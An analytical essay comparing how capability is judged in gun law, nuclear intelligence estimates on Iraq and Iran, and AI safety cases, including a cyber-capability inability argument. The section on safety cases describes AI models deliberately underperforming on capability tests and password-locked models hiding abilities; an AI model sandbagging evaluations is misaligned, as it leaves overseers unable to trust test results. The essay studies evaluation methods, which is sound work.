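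The same definition can also cover different things depending on who applies it. In April 2026, Crump reported, citing unnamed ATF sources, that a new draft would keep strict controls on plastic frames but allow certain metal products that the agency had restricted.

A fixed limit would be clearer, but if it were one hour, a manufacturer could design a kit that took 61 minutes. Anthropic's first safety policy set a fixed limit of 1 percent of the cost of training, and the company abandoned that limit after a year. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that a manufacturer in doubt can instead send its product to the ATF for an advance ruling.

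Much of the trouble comes from having to reduce eight answers to one yes or no. A court has to do this because it must convict or acquit, but an intelligence analyst or a tester of AI models can usually report separately how long the work would take, what is missing and who could supply it.

### Guns that used to fire, and parts in a drawer

The law on machine guns draws two further distinctions that are useful outside it. A machine gun is, roughly, a gun that keeps firing while the shooter holds the trigger. An ATF ruling on a pistol called the KG-9 explains that the legal definition covers three kinds of weapon:

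- weapons that fire automatically now;
- weapons that used to fire automatically, don't at present, and can readily be restored;
- weapons that have never fired automatically, but whose design makes this possible after a simple change to the existing parts.

The agency put the KG-9 in the last group. The difference between restoring a function and producing it for the first time matters a great deal when estimating capabilities. If a gun once fired automatically, there is direct evidence that it had everything it needed to do so. South Africa had likewise shown that it could build nuclear bombs before it dismantled its six. There is also direct evidence when an AI model's developer saw it complete a dangerous task before training it to refuse. If no version of a model has completed the task, an assessor has to rely on a forecast.

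The other distinction is who controls the parts. AmmoLand's *ATF Revised Machine Gun Definition Does Not Go Far Enough* (2026) quotes the current federal definition, which includes any combination of parts from which someone could assemble a machine gun, if the parts are in a person's possession or under their control. Someone who keeps a complete set of parts in two drawers therefore has a machine gun under this definition, but someone who could buy the parts from a shop does not. AmmoLand, which opposes strict gun laws, fears that a future government could use this wording against ordinary parts kits.

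Control of a full set of parts is a rather good test of how close someone is to a weapon. Pakistan reportedly kept its nuclear cores, warheads and delivery vehicles apart in the 1990s, but it had all of them, so it would pass. Iran in May 2025 would fail, as far as anyone has shown, because enriched uranium is only one part of a bomb. An armed group with a willing supplier would fail until the supplier delivered. Levite and Dalton also draw the line at finished but unassembled components.

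These definitions also depend on purpose, a test that is harder to apply to other weapons. Under the machine-gun definition, a single part counts only if someone designed and intended it "solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon, which excludes dual-use parts. The name of the "Buy Build Shoot" kit also makes its purpose plain. But the purpose of Iraq's aluminium tubes was not evident from the tubes themselves, and American analysts inferred it wrongly. Where equipment has more than one plausible use, a purpose test shifts the question from what the owner has to what the owner wants. That may be the right question for a government deciding whether to block a sale, but evidence that the owner wants a weapon doesn't show that the owner has one.

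### Stating the assumption

American intelligence analysts already work under ODNI analytic standards that would expose the missing premise about conversion. Analysts must keep information, assumptions and judgments apart. They should also explain how a judgment would change if an assumption behind it proved wrong and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their minds.

Part of the 2002 estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile might have read like this under those rules:

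> Iraq has not accounted for chemicals from which it could make about 200 tonnes of agent. We assume that it kept them and has used some of them to make weapons, but we have little specific evidence of either. If it lost or destroyed them, they add nothing to its stockpile. Records of their destruction would lower our estimate, and a sample of newly made agent would raise it.

A reader of that paragraph could still conclude that Iraq was dangerous, but would struggle to conclude that anyone had found 200 tonnes of material. The rules apply to analysts but not to the officials who quote them.

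### Showing that a model lacks a capability

AI developers who want to release a model have the opposite task of arguing that it *can't* do something. Many researchers want them to set out such arguments in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper on safety cases for AI, quotes a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The paper traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

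Clymer and colleagues (2024) distinguished four kinds of argument a developer might use. An *inability* argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm even without any safeguards. A *control* argument is that it couldn't do so with the existing safeguards. A *trustworthiness* argument is that it could but reliably won't, and a *deference* argument relies on the judgment of AI systems that have earned trust. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument for the models of its time, in which a developer defines capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the model crosses none of them.

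Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out in detail what such an argument would need for cyber attacks:

1. *Identify the risks.* The developer describes who might attack what, and how. An example is a person with some technical background but no cyber expertise, who uses the model to find flaws in software that runs critical infrastructure. The developer should test at least the easiest of these scenarios, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
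2. *Choose tasks that stand in for the real thing.* Goemans and colleagues suggest contests in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The developer has to show that failure at these tasks implies failure at the real attack.
3. *Set the pass mark.* This requires knowing how people of different skill perform without the model. In the example, the model must not raise the non-expert to the level of an apprentice in cyber security.
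4. *Run the tests.* People may work with the model, or the model may work alone. The second arrangement matters because a skilled attacker could build an automated agent that does better than a person typing questions.
5. *Show that the testers got the best out of the model.* They must rule out both insufficient effort on their own part and deliberate underperformance by the model.

Every step can fail. A company under commercial pressure may pick tasks that its model does badly. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer may not know which risks to list. A hostile state may fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws and get better results than the testers got with their own examples. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative pass marks as some protection against such surprises.

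They treat each claim as true or false and suggest that later work attach probabilities. A developer who is 90 percent sure that each of the five steps holds, with independent doubts about each, should be only 59 percent sure that they all do. If a step fails, the developer loses the argument that the model lacks the capability, but the failure doesn't show that the model has it.

Goemans and colleagues wrote that models of 2024 were very unlikely to be able to underperform on purpose. That is harder to assume of newer models, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could do this without detection in some tests. Fine-tuning remains one of the better checks, though experiments with password-locked models showed that fine-tuning on poor demonstrations sometimes recovers only part of a hidden ability.

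The most demanding form of elicitation in their template includes fine-tuning, along with tools and better harnesses. A developer who makes a successful inability argument on this basis has shown both that the model lacks the capability and that a determined user couldn't produce it with a similar amount of further training. The developer can't make the argument if the model succeeds at the first attempt, or if it fails every test until someone fine-tunes it. "We were unable to make an inability argument" is therefore true both of models that have a capability and of models that could merely acquire it, and readers can't tell from that statement alone which kind a model is.

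A safety case also has to be kept up to date, because a better harness can make last year's tests obsolete. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes it as lasting from the start of a system's development until its retirement. Goemans and colleagues want developers to watch for new kinds of attack, commit in advance to revising the argument, and be able to take the model offline quickly. They acknowledge that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the parameters are public, withdrawal won't help, so the original argument has to account for developments further in the future.

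### Who has to prove what

In a safety case, the developer has the burden of proof. That seems right, because the developer knows the most about the model, gains from its release and can delay it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays unreleased or under stricter safeguards.

This rule determines what the developer may do, but it doesn't show what the model can do. A claim that the model has the capability needs evidence, just as a claim that it lacks the capability does.

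American analysts went wrong over Iraq partly by confusing these burdens. The United Nations was entitled to make Iraq account for its old weapons, since only Iraq knew what had happened to them, and to keep sanctions in place until it did. The analysts treated Iraq's failure to account for the weapons as proof that they still existed.

### Five questions for an assessor

The gun factors, the analysts' rules and the inability argument have enough in common to yield a short list. Before writing that an actor has a capability, or nearly has it, an assessor should answer these questions:

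1. What is missing?
2. How long would it take to supply?
3. Who could supply it?
4. How reliably does conversion succeed?
5. Has it begun?

Most of the ATF's eight factors fit under the first four items on the list. The last item, whether work has begun, has no counterpart among the ATF's factors because the agency regulates the sale of a kit whether or not the buyer has started assembling it. For an intelligence estimate, that item may matter more than any other on the list. The American specialists who estimated in 1997 that Iraq would need five to seven years couldn't say when that period had started.

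The table applies the list to Iran just before the strikes of June 2025 and to a hypothetical AI model. The model failed a difficult cyber task in all 200 attempts. Testers then fine-tuned five copies on 300 demonstrations, which specialists had taken two months to write. Each round of training took three hours, and each of the five models then succeeded in about 65 percent of its attempts.

| Question | Iran, June 2025 | The invented model |
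|---|---|---|
| What is missing? | The last stage of enrichment and a metal core; the state of the warhead is unknown | A change in its parameters |
| How long to supply it? | Public forecasts ranged from weeks to a year | Three hours with the demonstrations, two months without |
| Who could supply it? | Iran | Anyone with the parameters and either the demonstrations or specialists to write them |
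| How reliably does conversion succeed? | Uncertain; 10 of the 27 countries that ever had both the capacity and a programme got a bomb | Five rounds of training out of five worked |
| Has it begun? | American agencies judged in March that it had not; inspectors could not check | The testers have finished it; nobody else is known to have started |

For Iran, an assessor would have been entitled to write:

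> Iran has enough uranium for nearly ten bombs if the uranium is enriched further. We have no evidence that Iran has a bomb or has decided to build one, but we have been unable to check for work on a warhead since 2021. We therefore have low confidence in any estimate of how long a bomb would take.

Saying that Iran was weeks from a bomb would have required evidence about the warhead. Inspectors had no such evidence, and the IAEA's conversion times don't provide it. It was fair to summarise the view of American agencies as being that Iran had no bomb programme, but that could not have been stated as a certainty either.

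For the model, the sentence would be:

> The model failed this task in all 200 attempts. After three hours of fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, modified copies succeeded about 65 percent of the time, so anyone with the parameters and similar demonstrations could probably make a model that does as well.

The assessor shouldn't shorten the first part to "the model can't do the task". If the original model succeeded in 1 percent of attempts, it would still fail 200 times in a row about 13 percent of the time, and an attacker who could make a thousand attempts unnoticed would almost certainly succeed at least once. The assessor also shouldn't write that the model has the capability. The testers showed that *other* models have it, and demonstrated that they know how to make those models. Those copies are now dangerous themselves, so the testers should guard them.

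Whether to release the original model is a separate decision, and the factual sentence stays the same whatever the company decides. If the company plans to publish the parameters, it should probably treat the model as past the threshold, since anyone with the demonstrations could add the capability in an afternoon. If it plans to keep the parameters and won't let customers fine-tune the model, the main danger is theft, and a company confident in its security might reasonably treat the model as below the threshold.

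### Cases the questions leave open

Some actors are hard to classify even after an assessor has answered all five questions. What counts as "missing" depends partly on how the assessor describes the capability, as with the model that needs a manual in its prompt. When only refusal training keeps a model from doing the task, it is unclear whether fine-tuning adds something or removes something. Excess description length doesn't resolve this, because it measures only how much information the fine-tuning added.

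Time is continuous too. An assessor deciding when to act can draw a line by comparing how long conversion would take with how long detection and response would take, which is less arbitrary than a cutoff of one hour or 1 percent. But that line moves whenever monitoring gets better or worse, even if the actor does nothing.

Even whether conversion has begun can be unclear. Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 percent was the start of conversion if Iran had decided to build a bomb, but not if it only wanted to keep the option. Fine-tuning a model poses a different problem, because the work may take only three hours and an outsider will usually learn that it has begun after it has finished.
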